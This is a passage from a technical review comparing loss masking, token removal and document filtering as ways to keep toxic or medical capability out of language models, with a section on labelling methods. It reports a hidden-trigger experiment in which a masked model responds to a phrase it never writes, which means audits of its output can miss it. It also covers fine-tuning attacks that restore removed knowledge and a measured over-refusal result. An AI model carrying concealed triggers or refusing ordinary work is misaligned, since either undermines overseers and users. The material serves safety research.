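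| Unlikelihood training | 178 million | 34 million, penalised | 17.91 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Masking didn't make the model worse at predicting clean Reddit text, but unlikelihood training did, probably because penalising toxic sentences also made harmless ones in the same style less likely. On the original kind of data, all the new models had a perplexity of 10.82 or 10.83.

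To measure understanding, the team trained a simple classifier on each model's hidden states to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. The classifier worked no better for the model trained only on clean sentences than for the original, but it worked better for the masked model than even for the model trained normally on all the Reddit text. The masked model and the clean-sentence model were trained to predict the same kind of text, so the difference must have come from the 115 million masked tokens in the masked model's input.

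The team also had each model continue 2,000 prompts and scored the replies for toxicity. The ordinary model was by far the most toxic, and the masked and unlikelihood models had the best balance between low toxicity and good recognition. The team scored the replies with a different tool from the labeller, so this test is more convincing than the toxicity test by Korbak and colleagues, who used the same classifier for both. The advantage remained after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

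The masked model did learn some toxicity. In shorter runs, Wang and colleagues raised the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million tokens to 320 million. As the amount grew, the masked models recognised abuse better, but their replies also became more toxic, though much less than with ordinary training. Toxic sentences that the labelling missed could explain this, since the model trains on them as usual. So could the tone of the clean replies that people write to abusive comments.

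The understanding test uses a classifier with 8,000 labelled examples. It can show that the hidden states contain information about toxicity, but not that the model will use that information when a user asks it to moderate a discussion.

Their experiment with fictitious authors is more direct evidence, because the model had to answer questions. Before fine-tuning, 57.5% of its answers contained a name, because it copied names from the questions. Fine-tuning with the authors' names masked reduced that share to 4.1%, while the model kept most of the facts. Masking therefore suppressed something the model already did. The formula for the ideal probabilities gives a likely reason. At the start of an answer, only examples that began with something other than a name counted towards the loss, so the model learned to begin with "she" or "his works".

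Unlikelihood training reduced the share further, to 1.5%. It also made 22.3% of the answers fully correct, compared with 20.8% for masking. Penalties may therefore be safer with exact labels, such as a list of names, than with toxicity labels.

### Masked text inside the model

A model may still have information about text that it doesn't write. In a second experiment, Kosireddy and Lucas fine-tuned a model to add a fixed notice whenever an email contained a specific odd phrase, and masked the loss on the phrase. The model never wrote the phrase in 100 samples from an empty prompt, yet it added the notice 89% of the time when the phrase was in the prompt. Anyone who audits a masked model by reading what it writes could therefore miss text that it has learned to recognise and respond to.

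*Loss Masking Under the Hood*, a follow-up by the same two researchers, is on the programme of PrivateNLP's *Seventh Workshop on Privacy in Natural Language Processing* (2026). Yuan and colleagues cite it for the finding that the model's hidden states still encode the identity of masked text. One would expect this from the five-token example, where "tablet" still affects two later predictions.

It matters most if the developer releases the weights. Someone who has them can inspect the hidden states or fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning may only have to teach the model to write what it already represents. Wang and colleagues leave resistance to jailbreaks for future work. Until someone tests it, a developer shouldn't assume that a masked model is harder to misuse than one trained normally and then taught to refuse.

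### Choosing between masking, removal and flagging

A developer who wants the model to lack a capability should start with removal, since it cuts off both ways of learning from the flagged words. Masking is a reasonable fallback if the labels have low precision, because a wrongly masked word can still help with later predictions, while removing it would leave a gap in clean text. The developer could also combine the two by removing the tokens that the labeller is sure about and masking the doubtful ones. Flagging is unsuitable for this purpose because the model still trains on every harmful word.

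Masking is the best fit for a model that needs to understand a subject but should never write about it, such as a content moderator, as long as the mask covers complete passages and not just keywords.

Flagging suits a provider who wants some users to get the harmful text and others not to. Masking doesn't reliably allow this, because the model isn't trained to write the masked text. The flag must come before the harmful passage, like the token that Lee and colleagues put in front of hazardous sentences. Yuan and colleagues attach their flag to the word itself, so it affects only what comes afterwards, and the model still learns to write the first flagged word in an ordinary context.

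A provider who chooses flagging also has to accept some leakage. When Lee and colleagues asked their model open-ended questions about hazardous biology without the token, 6.9% of its replies contained details that at least one of three automated judges rated actionable, compared with 45.0% for the original chat model.

A developer can also flag a passage with a warning and mask its loss. The model would then read the harmful text with the warning but not be trained to generate it, which might help a moderation model learn where abuse begins and ends. Yuan and colleagues tested flagging and masking only separately, so a developer who wants to combine them should first compare the combination with masking alone on a small model.

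## Document and token filtering compared

Masking or removing tokens keeps the clean text around a harmful passage, but the developer has to label the corpus token by token. To test whether this extra precision produces a better model, Rathi and Radford trained models from scratch with document filtering, loss masking and token removal, and compared them with models trained on unfiltered text.

### The models and the tests

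Medicine was the forget domain and everything else was the retain domain. Rathi and Radford used biology as a warning sign because it is the retained subject closest to medicine, so a filter that removes too much should damage it first.

They trained each version at several sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu. Each model got the amount of text that makes the best use of its computing budget. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models trained on about 36 billion tokens.

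The main measure was the loss on text that the models hadn't seen: PubMed articles for medicine, bioRxiv articles for biology, and arXiv and PhilPapers articles for other subjects. A good filter raises the medical loss and leaves the other losses unchanged. Only the 1.8-billion-parameter models were tested on exam questions, because the smaller models were too weak to answer them even when trained on unfiltered data.

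### Equal medical loss, less damage to biology

In the most direct comparison, Rathi and Radford varied each classifier's threshold so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. They measured each model's loss on medical text, which should be high, and on biology text, which should be low. Whenever token and document filtering led to the same medical loss, token filtering led to a lower biology loss.

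This comparison is fair because it matches the filters by how much they weaken the model's grasp of medicine. A token filter might hide 10% of the text and a document filter might drop 30%. If both leave the model equally bad at medicine, the better filter is the one that does less damage to its other abilities.

The result also fits the corpus counts, because a document filter can remove scattered medical text only by dropping whole pages that are mostly about something else.

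### Compute slowdown

To measure how filtering changes with model size, Rathi and Radford asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to be equally bad at medicine. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute C reaches a medical loss of L_f, and an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with a smaller amount, C_b. The compute slowdown is C / C_b. (They define the ratio the other way up, so a slowdown of 100 times appears in their formula as 1/100.)

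They found C_b by plotting the loss of the unfiltered models against their compute, both on logarithmic scales, and reading off the compute at which the line reaches L_f. If the unfiltered models follow a power law, L = k·C^(−α), the slowdown is

C / C_b = (L_f / L_b)^(1/α),

where L_b is the loss of an unfiltered model trained with the full compute C.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 times for token removal and around 30 times for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, and token filtering was more effective than document filtering at every size.

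The losses differ by less than these slowdowns do, because α is usually small. With an α of 0.05, chosen only for illustration, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss 19% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss 56% higher.

When training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of that number. The document-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model did about as well as one with 22 million.

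The second of these sizes is a reason to treat the 7,000 figure with caution. The smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters, and by the same rule the largest used only about 890 times as much compute as the smallest. Unless the baseline included a smaller model, the 7,000 figure is extrapolated beyond the measured points. The figure for document filtering is well within the measured range.

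A more important problem with comparing 7,000 to 30 is that each classifier used the threshold that gave it the highest F1 score, so the filters may have removed different amounts of text and done different amounts of damage to biology. A developer more worried about missed text would lower the document classifier's threshold, which would increase both the slowdown from document filtering and the damage to biology. The 521-million-parameter test is therefore better evidence that tokens are the better unit, although its result is less striking.

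The filter also has to start early. In a separate series of masked models, delaying the start by 40% of training made filtering about ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the last part of the corpus to save labelling therefore loses most of the benefit.

### Exam questions and open answers

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on 122,000 multiple-choice questions to teach them the format, then gave them three medical tests: an Indian entrance exam, the United States licensing exam and the medical part of MMLU. All the filtered models scored near chance on the two exams. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the licensing exam and the MMLU questions. On other subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one, except that token filtering slightly lowered the biology score.

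The exams are good evidence that both filters work, but weaker evidence about which works better, because two filters are hard to tell apart when scores are near chance.

The gap was wider when the models had to write their own answers. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned them for chat and asked them health questions that people often search for, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. The paper has two versions of the result:

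| Drop relative to the unfiltered model | Main text | Figure caption |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance and coherence | 4 times | 3 times |
| Correctness | 10 times | up to 20 times |

The words "up to" might reconcile the correctness figures if one kind of token filtering did much worse than the other, but they don't explain why relevance and coherence fell fourfold in one place and threefold in the other. The safest claim is that correctness fell roughly tenfold or more. Document filtering had a smaller effect in both versions.

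The paper also prints answers to five randomly chosen questions. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model at least mentioned contaminated food, though it named the wrong causes. The masked model gave bullying and social media as causes, and the token-removal model described a kind of cell division. The document-filtered model also correctly named blood thinners as a treatment for a clot in an artery, while neither token-filtered model named a suitable drug. The document-filtered model may have learned this from medical remarks in documents that the filter kept. All three models failed to explain how to tell a cold from Covid, and interpreted "cold" as a low temperature.

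Filtering made answers to ordinary instructions unrelated to medicine at most slightly worse, though this comparison used a single training run.

### Relearning medicine

An adversary who has the weights can try to put the medical knowledge back. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles and counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's medical loss. They included RMU, the method that edits a finished model's weights to remove knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, the results relative to RMU were:

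| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

Token removal therefore took nearly nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, and more than four times as much as masking. (The paper's introduction has a rounder figure of ten times for the advantage over RMU.)

This is the clearest measured difference between masking and removal. One would expect it if a masked model already represents the medical words and fine-tuning only has to teach it to write them. It also supports starting with removal when the aim is to keep a capability out of a model.

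The test also shows that a high loss before the attack is a poor predictor of resistance to it. The RMU model's medical loss started three times as high as the token-removal model's, but most of that difference disappeared within a few steps.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that knows no medicine should ideally say so when a patient asks for advice. To see whether models could learn this, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

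The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model over-refused, turning down ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-removal model only has to separate words that were in its training data from words that weren't. This would also explain the other two results. The masked model's training text still included every medical word, so medical questions are no less familiar to it than to the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model's training text included many of these words in documents about other subjects, so it can't cleanly separate medical words from others in this way.

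The refusal results call for caution for two reasons. First, if the token-removal model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, the unfiltered model refused at most half of them. That is low for a model that had just been trained to refuse them, and a little more training might have closed the gap. Second, the document-filtered model's over-refusal depended on the form of the refusal. When the models had to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence, it refused few ordinary questions and was only slightly behind the unfiltered model on health questions. The token-removal model still did much better than both.

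Telling medicine from everything else is also easy. In another test, Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of 61-million-parameter models to separate neurology from infectious disease. The classifiers performed much worse on token-filtered models than on unfiltered or document-filtered ones. Token filtering would probably make it harder for a developer to get a model to refuse questions on one medical subject but help with another.

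### Whether the loss is a fair measure

The matched test and the compute slowdown both depend on the loss on medical text, and Rathi and Radford concede that this measure favours masking. A model trained with loss masking gives medical words a low probability whether or not it has learned any medicine from reading them. Removal has the same advantage, because it also masks the loss.

They address this with the question tests. The multiple-choice exams are particularly useful because the model only has to write the letter of an answer, so a reluctance to write medical words shouldn't lower its score. The masked model's poor results even on these exams are good evidence that it hadn't learned much medicine by reading alone.

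But the question tests used one threshold for each classifier, and the matched test measured only loss. No experiment in the paper varies the thresholds and compares the filters on exam questions at equal damage to biology. The exam results come close to such a comparison, since the token-filtered models did worse on two medical tests and about as well on most other subjects. However, the scores near chance and the small drop in biology leave some doubt.

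The way Rathi and Radford prepared the test texts can also hide labelling mistakes. They used a language model to remove documents on the wrong subject, then removed unrelated tokens with the same labelling method that supplied the training labels for their token classifier. If this method mistakes "enzyme" for a medical word, the token filter will tend to hide the word in training, and the model will get worse at using it. The cleaning would also delete the word from the biology test, so the damage would not appear in the biology loss. Similarly, medical text that the labels miss could pass through the filter and also be removed from the medical test.

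Rathi and Radford don't discuss this overlap. Their exam questions don't have it, because other people wrote the questions and nobody removed tokens from them. The slight drop in the biology exam score suggests that the effect is real but small.

### From medicine to hazardous knowledge

Rathi and Radford call medicine a representative proxy, but it differs from hazardous subjects in ways that matter for the choice of unit.

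Medical text is much more common than hazardous text. More than a third of the documents in FineWeb-Edu were over 10% medical, whereas the word list and classifier in *Deep Ignorance* together dropped about 1% of web documents at a threshold of 0.5. When a document filter drops so little, a token filter has little clean text to save. Its remaining advantage would be in catching hazardous passages inside harmless documents, and how much that helps depends on how many such passages there are.

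Medicine also has its own vocabulary, which makes its tokens fairly easy to label. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review of research on models with public weights, lists as an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous capabilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones. Its example is computer security, where attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. Token labels can't separate two uses of the same sentence. Even for this kind of knowledge, Rathi and Radford think filtering is safer than relying on current safeguards added after pretraining.

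Another question in the review is whether models could work out something dangerous from text that a filter correctly judged harmless. Labelling smaller units wouldn't help with this, just as it wouldn't help with the three sentences that together reveal the vet's address.

The models are also small. The trend up to 1.8 billion parameters is encouraging, but Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through or from a handful it finds with a search tool. They call for tests on models with more than seven billion parameters. They also argue that filtering would still be useful if the trend reversed, because a model that lacks the knowledge has to reason about the subject at length, which gives a monitoring system more text in which to spot misuse.

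### A partial replication

Glarou and Jaggi come closest to an independent replication. They used token removal as a baseline for their gradient-ascent method, so they built their own document and token classifiers for medicine and trained models of four sizes on FineWeb-Edu. Their document filter was stricter than the one that produced the 30-fold slowdown. It dropped a fifth of the corpus, including 99% of the medical documents, but fewer than half of the documents it dropped were medical.

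At the three smaller sizes, token removal hid 15% of the tokens. At about a billion parameters it hid 20%, the same share that the document filter dropped. The changes in loss relative to an unfiltered model of that size were:

| Measure | Document filtering | Token removal |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Loss on answers to general questions | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| Loss on answers to biology questions | +0.44 | +1.01 |
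| Loss on answers to medical questions | +1.27 | +3.04 |
| PubMed tokens needed to catch up | 0.10 million | 0.23 million |

For the same amount of text removed, token removal did more than twice as much damage as document removal to both medicine and biology. The medicine result agrees with Rathi and Radford. The damage to biology was about a third of the damage to medicine under both filters, and the two filters' ratios were similarly close at the smaller sizes.

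These results don't contradict the matched test. To suppress medicine as much as token removal did, a document filter would have to remove many more documents, and the extra ones would contain less medicine and more of everything else. The harm to biology would probably grow faster than the suppression of medicine. But Glarou and Jaggi didn't match the filters on medical loss, so they confirmed that token removal suppresses medicine more strongly, but didn't show that it does less harm to biology for the same suppression.

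The figures for general web text are slightly biased against token removal. Glarou and Jaggi measured that loss on documents that their document filter would have kept, which is the only kind of text the document-filtered model was trained on. The question tests don't have this bias, and they show the same pattern.

Token removal's advantage in fine-tuning resistance was much smaller than in the original study. Undoing token removal by fine-tuning took 1.26 times as many PubMed tokens as undoing document filtering at 113 million parameters, and 2.16 times as many at about a billion. In Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models, it took nearly nine times as many. Their larger model may explain some of the gap, since the ratio seems to grow with size. The stricter document filter probably explains some too, because it lets fewer medical documents through and so leaves the adversary more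 to teach.

Glarou and Jaggi also found a weakness in the measure that both studies use. They tested their models again at the point where each had caught up with the unfiltered model on PubMed text. At 521 million parameters, the gap between the document-filtered model's loss on medical questions and the unfiltered model's had grown from 1.37 to 1.54. For the token-removal model, the gap had shrunk from 2.64 to 2.34. The models had evidently learned to predict medical papers without recovering much of their ability to answer questions. Token counts of this kind therefore understate how much fine-tuning a useful medical model would need.

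Token labels weren't better than document labels for every purpose. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to whole medical documents in 113-million-parameter models, undoing it took 3.05 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering alone. When they applied it only to the medical tokens in those documents, undoing it took 2.43 or 2.94 times as much, depending on how they chose the tokens. These documents came from the most medical end of the corpus, where about 70% of tokens are medical, so there was little non-medical text for token labelling to spare. Glarou and Jaggi also suspect that errors in the token labels weakened the effect.

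### Other concepts and other units

Tyagi and colleagues provide some evidence that masking during pretraining works for a very different concept. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 15,000 code documents, 10,000 of which contained one of a hundred invented private values. Without masking, an attacker given the first three quarters of a value could recover the rest for 97% of the values. The strictest mask reduced this to 2%, while masking equal numbers of random tokens left it above 90%. Any mask reduces the amount of training, so this control shows that the choice of tokens made the difference. They compared masking with dropping whole conversations only in fine-tuning, so that comparison doesn't replicate the pretraining result.

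Nobody seems to have published a comparison of document and token filtering on models above 1.8 billion parameters. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* used document filtering alone.

No published study appears to plot medical loss against biology loss for document, sentence and token filtering together, so a developer who prefers sentence filtering has to guess how it would compare. In the ferry article, a sentence filter would remove the same 20 words as a good token filter, because the medical advice fills two whole sentences. It would do worse on a sentence like "The ferry has a doctor on board and a café on the upper deck", because it would have to remove both the doctor and the café or keep both. If most medical text on the web comes in whole sentences, sentence filtering could achieve most of the gain from token filtering with far fewer labels.

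## Labelling sentences and tokens directly

A developer who filters sentences or tokens usually has to create the labels from scratch. Documents sometimes have labels already, but a paper rarely comes with its medical words marked, for example.

A token also means little on its own. "Tablet" can be a pill, a computer or a slab of stone, and "an hour before" is medical advice only after certain other words. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a tool that checks a chatbot's reply for harm as the chatbot writes it. Its developers argue that a single token has no stable label because harm often comes from a combination of words. They inspected FineHarm, a dataset that labels every token for harm, and found a lot of noise in its labels. For their own benchmark, they split replies into sentences and judged each sentence together with everything before it.

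*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes several methods the FineHarm team tried for labelling harmful tokens. In one, they compared a model that had safety training with one that didn't, and flagged tokens whose probabilities differed greatly between the two. In another, they asked GPT-4o-mini to make each harmful reply harmless by deleting words, and flagged the words it deleted. Neither method was reliable enough when they checked the results by hand, so they used a rule based on parts of speech instead. The deletion method can miss harmful tokens because removing one verb can be enough to make an instruction harmless, which leaves the rest of the harmful passage unflagged.

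Annotators also disagree about where a span starts and ends. In the ferry article, one might mark only "tablet" and another the whole of "take a tablet an hour before boarding". They agree that the advice is medical, but only one of the seven words has a label from both.

Finally, the labeller has to read the whole corpus. Screening documents with a word list first would save most of the work, but it would also skip some of the documents that look harmless but contain a few harmful sentences, and those documents are the main reason to label tokens.

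### From autoencoder features to token labels

Rathi and Radford took their labels from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, instead of marking words by hand. To do this they used a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool that supplied the segment labels for MANCELLE-3B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's hidden state at each token from a few features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. The strength of a feature at a token is called its activation, and most activations are zero.

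They used a ready-made autoencoder with about 16,000 features. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged from the description whether the feature was medical. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, about 600 medical features remained. The developer's definition of medicine is used only when judging the descriptions, so changing it means judging 16,000 short descriptions again, without rereading the text.

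A token gets a medical label if at least two of the 600 features activate on it at least four standard deviations above their means. One feature isn't enough, because some of their descriptions are wrong and some features are very broad. A feature for health in general may also activate on biochemistry, which Rathi and Radford don't count as medicine.

The threshold of four standard deviations is stricter for broad features than for narrow ones. Suppose a feature is active on a share q of tokens, always at the same strength, and is zero elsewhere. To pass, it needs an activation of

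q + 4√(q(1 − q))

times that strength. For a feature active on 1% of tokens, this is 0.41, so it passes whenever it is active. For one active on 10% of tokens, it is 1.3, so it never passes. Real activations vary in strength, and a broad feature will sometimes pass, but the rule still favours specific evidence over a general medical flavour.

These two conditions mostly find keywords. To capture whole phrases, Rathi and Radford added an adjacency rule: a token next to a labelled one also gets a label if any of the 600 features has a positive activation there, however weak. They repeat this until no more labels change. With invented activations, one sentence from the ferry article might look like this:

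| Words | Features above the threshold | Any medical feature active | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| If you get | 0 | no | clean |
| seasick | 3 | yes | medical |
| take a | 0 | yes | medical, by adjacency |
| tablet | 2 | yes | medical |
| an hour | 0 | yes | medical, by adjacency |
| before | 0 | no | clean |
| boarding | 0 | yes | clean |

The rule recovers most of the advice from two keywords, but it stops at the first token with no active medical feature. "Boarding" stays unlabelled because "before" separates it from the labelled words. The next sentence, "Sip some water and lie down until it passes", may have no word strong enough to start a span, in which case the rule misses all of it.

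Labels can also spread too far. If each of the 600 features were active on one unrelated token in 1,000, independently of the others, about 45% of unrelated tokens would have at least one active feature. A label would then extend an average of 0.8 tokens past each end of a medical phrase. If each feature were active on five unrelated tokens in 1,000, the average would be about 19 tokens. A label placed on a keyword by mistake would spread in the same way.

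The errors probably differ between the start and end of a phrase. Gemma processes text from left to right, so in "insert the catheter" its activations at "insert" can't reflect "catheter", and "insert" gets a label only if the earlier text already suggested medicine. After a medical phrase ends, it is still in the model's context, so weak medical activations may continue into the next clause.

*NExT-Guard* (2026), which also labels tokens with autoencoder features, flags a token only if a relevant feature is active and the text as a whole is unsafe, because the same features are also active in safe texts. A similar rule in a pipeline for medicine would remove many mistakes, but it would also remove correct labels from documents that are mostly about something else.

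The last step transfers the labels to another tokenizer, because the models that Rathi and Radford trained divide text into tokens differently from Gemma. If a medical Gemma token covers even part of a new token, the whole new token is labelled medical, so a labelled span can grow slightly but never shrink. For example, if Gemma splits "seasick" in two and only "sick" is labelled, the whole word gets the label under a tokenizer that keeps it as one token.

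Rathi and Radford chose these settings mostly by looking at the results, and they describe the labels as noisy in systematic ways.

### A smaller classifier for the whole corpus

Rathi and Radford used Gemma to label a sample and trained a smaller classifier on it, because running Gemma over the whole corpus would have been too expensive. The training set had 8.2 million tokens drawn from 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them from academic and book collections and the rest from the web. The test set had 0.82 million tokens, all from FineWeb-Edu, the corpus they wanted to filter.

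As the example of "virus" showed, the classifier needs the text on both sides of a token. Rathi and Radford therefore trained two language models, one that reads forwards and one that reads backwards, and joined their hidden states at each token. If fᵢ and gᵢ are the two hidden states at token i, the probability that the token is medical is

p = σ(w · [fᵢ, gᵢ] + c),

where σ turns any number into a probability, and w and c are the only values that the classifier learns from the labels. In the final version there are 1,793 of these values. They left the two language models unchanged because a classifier with so few adjustable values is less likely to learn the mistakes in noisy labels.

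| Underlying model | Parameters | F1, mostly papers | F1, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| Small model that fills in hidden words | 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Forward and backward pair | 2 × 61 million | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Same, with half its training text from PubMed | 2 × 61 million | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Larger pair | 2 × 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
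| Final pair | 2 × 224 million | 0.856 | 0.894 |

Replacing the model that fills in hidden words with the forward and backward pair gave the largest gain on web pages, from 0.834 to 0.880. Adding medical papers to the pair's training text helped on papers but slightly hurt on web pages, so a developer should choose that text to match the corpus. To check whether F1 mattered for filtering, Rathi and Radford set each classifier to flag exactly 20% of tokens, trained models on the filtered data, and found that classifiers with higher F1 made better filters.

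These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, so a classifier that corrected a mistake in the labels would score lower. Rathi and Radford accept this, since they want the classifier to be more accurate than its noisy labels.

The test set also seems to contain far more medicine than the web. Rathi and Radford report an 11% error rate for the final classifier, which is consistent with its F1 score of 0.894 only if between 46% and 57% of the tested tokens were medical. If half of them were, and precision and recall were both 89.4%, the classifier would have flagged 10.6% of the non-medical tokens. With the same false-positive and false-negative rates, its precision would be only about 53% in a corpus where 12% of the tokens are medical.

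The real precision is probably better than that. If the classifier flagged one clean token in ten at random, almost every document would have some flagged tokens, but 23% of FineWeb-Edu documents had none. So the false flags must be concentrated in certain documents, presumably those on subjects close to medicine. Still, the 90% precision assumed in the earlier calculation for a thousand documents may be too high. A developer should measure precision on a random sample of the corpus.

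### Why the document classifier's 0.941 is a different measure

The document classifier uses the same pair of language models and the same 128,000 documents, but its F1 score of 0.941 is measured over documents rather than tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each document by judging whether it was explicitly focused on medical science or research. The ferry article isn't, so calling it clean counts as correct, even though 20 medical words pass the filter.

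Counting the same decisions in tokens gives a very different score. In the earlier sample of a thousand documents, the filter caught 90,000 medical tokens, missed 32,800 and wasted 90,000 clean ones. Its F1 score in tokens is

2 × 90,000 / (2 × 90,000 + 90,000 + 32,800) = 0.59.

This figure depends on the assumption that the kept documents were 4% medical. It also can't be compared directly with the token classifier's 0.894, which comes from a test set with much more medical text. A fair comparison would run both classifiers on the same random documents and count tokens for both.

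### What it costs to label every token

Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about six. If the labeller has n parameters and the model being trained has N, labelling the training text costs

2n / 6N = n / 3N

of the training compute, however long the text is.

Rathi and Radford call their final classifier a 224-million-parameter model, but that seems to be the size of each of its two models, which would make the total about 448 million. They describe the first version as two models of 61 million parameters each, or 122 million altogether. The dimensions they give for the 224-million size also match a single model. Its 14 layers, with hidden states of 896 numbers, have about 135 million parameters, and the table that stores a vector for each token has about 90 million.

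| Labeller | Parameters | Share of training a 1.8B model | Share of training a 100B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of 61-million models | 122 million | 2% | 0.04% |
| Final pair | 448 million | 8% | 0.15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | about 170% | 3% |

If the 224 million were the total, the final pair's shares would be 4% and 0.07%. The pair also takes somewhat less computation than the table's figure, because looking up a token's vector takes almost none. Counting only the layers, the pair takes about 5% of the computation needed to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model.

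The final classifier has 448 million parameters, more than ModernBERT-large, so it doesn't support Rathi and Radford's claim that small specialised models beat large general ones. The pair of 61-million-parameter models does support it, because together they have less than a third of ModernBERT-large's parameters and still scored 0.880 on web pages. A developer on a small budget could reasonably use the smaller pair, since the final classifier takes nearly four times as much computation to raise the score by 0.014.

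Training the labeller takes additional compute. Each half of the final pair trained on about 18 billion tokens, four times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Training both halves took roughly 12% as much compute as training the largest filtered model. That is substantial for a single small model, but Rathi and Radford could use one labeller for all their experiments, and for a 100-billion-parameter model the labeller would take less than 0.01% as much compute as the model itself.

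### Asking a language model to mark the spans

A developer could also ask a large language model to mark the spans. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) compares three methods: putting tags around each span, quoting it, or giving its position in the text. Tagging gave the most consistent results. Quoting needs fewer tokens and did about as well overall, but a program has to find the quoted words in the original, which is a problem if the model changes them or they occur twice. Giving positions worked well only when the input already had numbers in it.

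*CANS* (2026), a study of how to steer a model through its neurons, uses a classifier to label each reply as toxic or not, then uses GPT-5.6 Sol to mark toxic expressions by character position. The prompt includes an instruction to check that the characters at those positions match the marked expression. GPT-5.6 Sol can't change the classifier's label and must pick a toxic expression from every reply labelled toxic, so this method can't correct the classifier's false positives.

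Language models are much cheaper annotators than people. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two at marking errors in computer-written reports averaging 118 words. For 1,000 reports, crowdworkers cost about $500, Claude 3.7 Sonnet $10.50 and o3-mini $3.60. At those rates, a sample of 8.2 million words would cost about $35,000 with crowdworkers and $250 with o3-mini.

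Rathi and Radford trained their largest model on about 36 billion tokens. If four tokens make three words, having o3-mini mark that much text would cost over $800,000. Even a developer who trusts a language model's spans would therefore use them to train a smaller classifier to label the whole corpus.

A language model may be a better choice than an autoencoder for labelling the sample when the concept is narrow, because it can follow a written definition. An autoencoder can only use the features it has, and Rathi and Radford warn that one trained on a small model may lack suitable features in harder domains. They also tried giving each token the label of its sentence or document, which requires no span marking.

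### How well annotators agree

Recent studies mostly find that people agree only moderately when labelling spans, and that models agree with people less than people agree with each other. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), annotators marked errors in translations. Two rounds of human annotation overlapped with an F1 score of 0.45, while the overlap between people and each of four language models was 0.30 or 0.31. For propaganda techniques in news articles, Kasner and colleagues used a scale where 1 means identical spans and categories. Expert annotators scored 0.31 with each other, and the best model scored 0.16 against the experts' labels.

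These tasks are harder than marking medical text in one respect, because the annotators also had to choose a category for each span. Toxicity is a closer comparison. The models in *Something Just Like TRuST* had to find the toxic words that people had marked:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, fine-tuned on the task | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
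| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

A small fine-tuned model did best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed more than half of the toxic words, while GPT-4o missed about a fifth but flagged many clean ones. The choice of model can therefore determine whether a filter wastes more clean text or misses more toxic text, even before anyone sets a threshold. These models are at least a year old, so newer ones may well do better.

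*MUTEX* is an exception. Its annotators marked toxic words in Urdu posts and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Marking individual words in a sentence is probably easier than marking hazardous passages in a long article. None of these studies measured agreement on hazardous biology.

A model's annotations can be correct even when they have low agreement with human ones. Kasner and colleagues checked a sample by hand and judged 49.5% of the models' annotations fully correct, compared with 45.3% of the crowdworkers'. Even the models' correct annotations overlapped only 24% with human ones when the category also had to match. Two annotators can evidently both be right about different spans, so a developer shouldn't treat one person's spans as the only correct answer.

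Some of the disagreement is about boundaries, which matter less with larger units. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, the toxic span was the entire sentence in about a third of cases, and most models did much better on those than on shorter spans. This favours labelling sentences, but annotators can still disagree about what counts as the concept. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), people and models labelled sentences for evaluative language, such as praise or criticism. Agreement was too low for either set of labels to be reliable training data, and the researchers suggest that marking spans might have worked better.

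Clear guidelines should reduce both kinds of disagreement. When Kasner and colleagues left the detailed guidelines out of the prompt, Llama 3.3's F1 score fell from 0.20 to 0.11 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.25 to 0.20. For a medical filter, the guidelines should specify whether a span includes the timing of a dose as well as the drug, and whether advice without medical words counts. Kasner and colleagues also recommend checking a model's spans against a sample that experts have marked by hand.

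## Projecting document labels onto spans

A developer who has document labels can derive token labels from them instead of marking spans. In the simplest form of label projection, each token inherits the label of its document.

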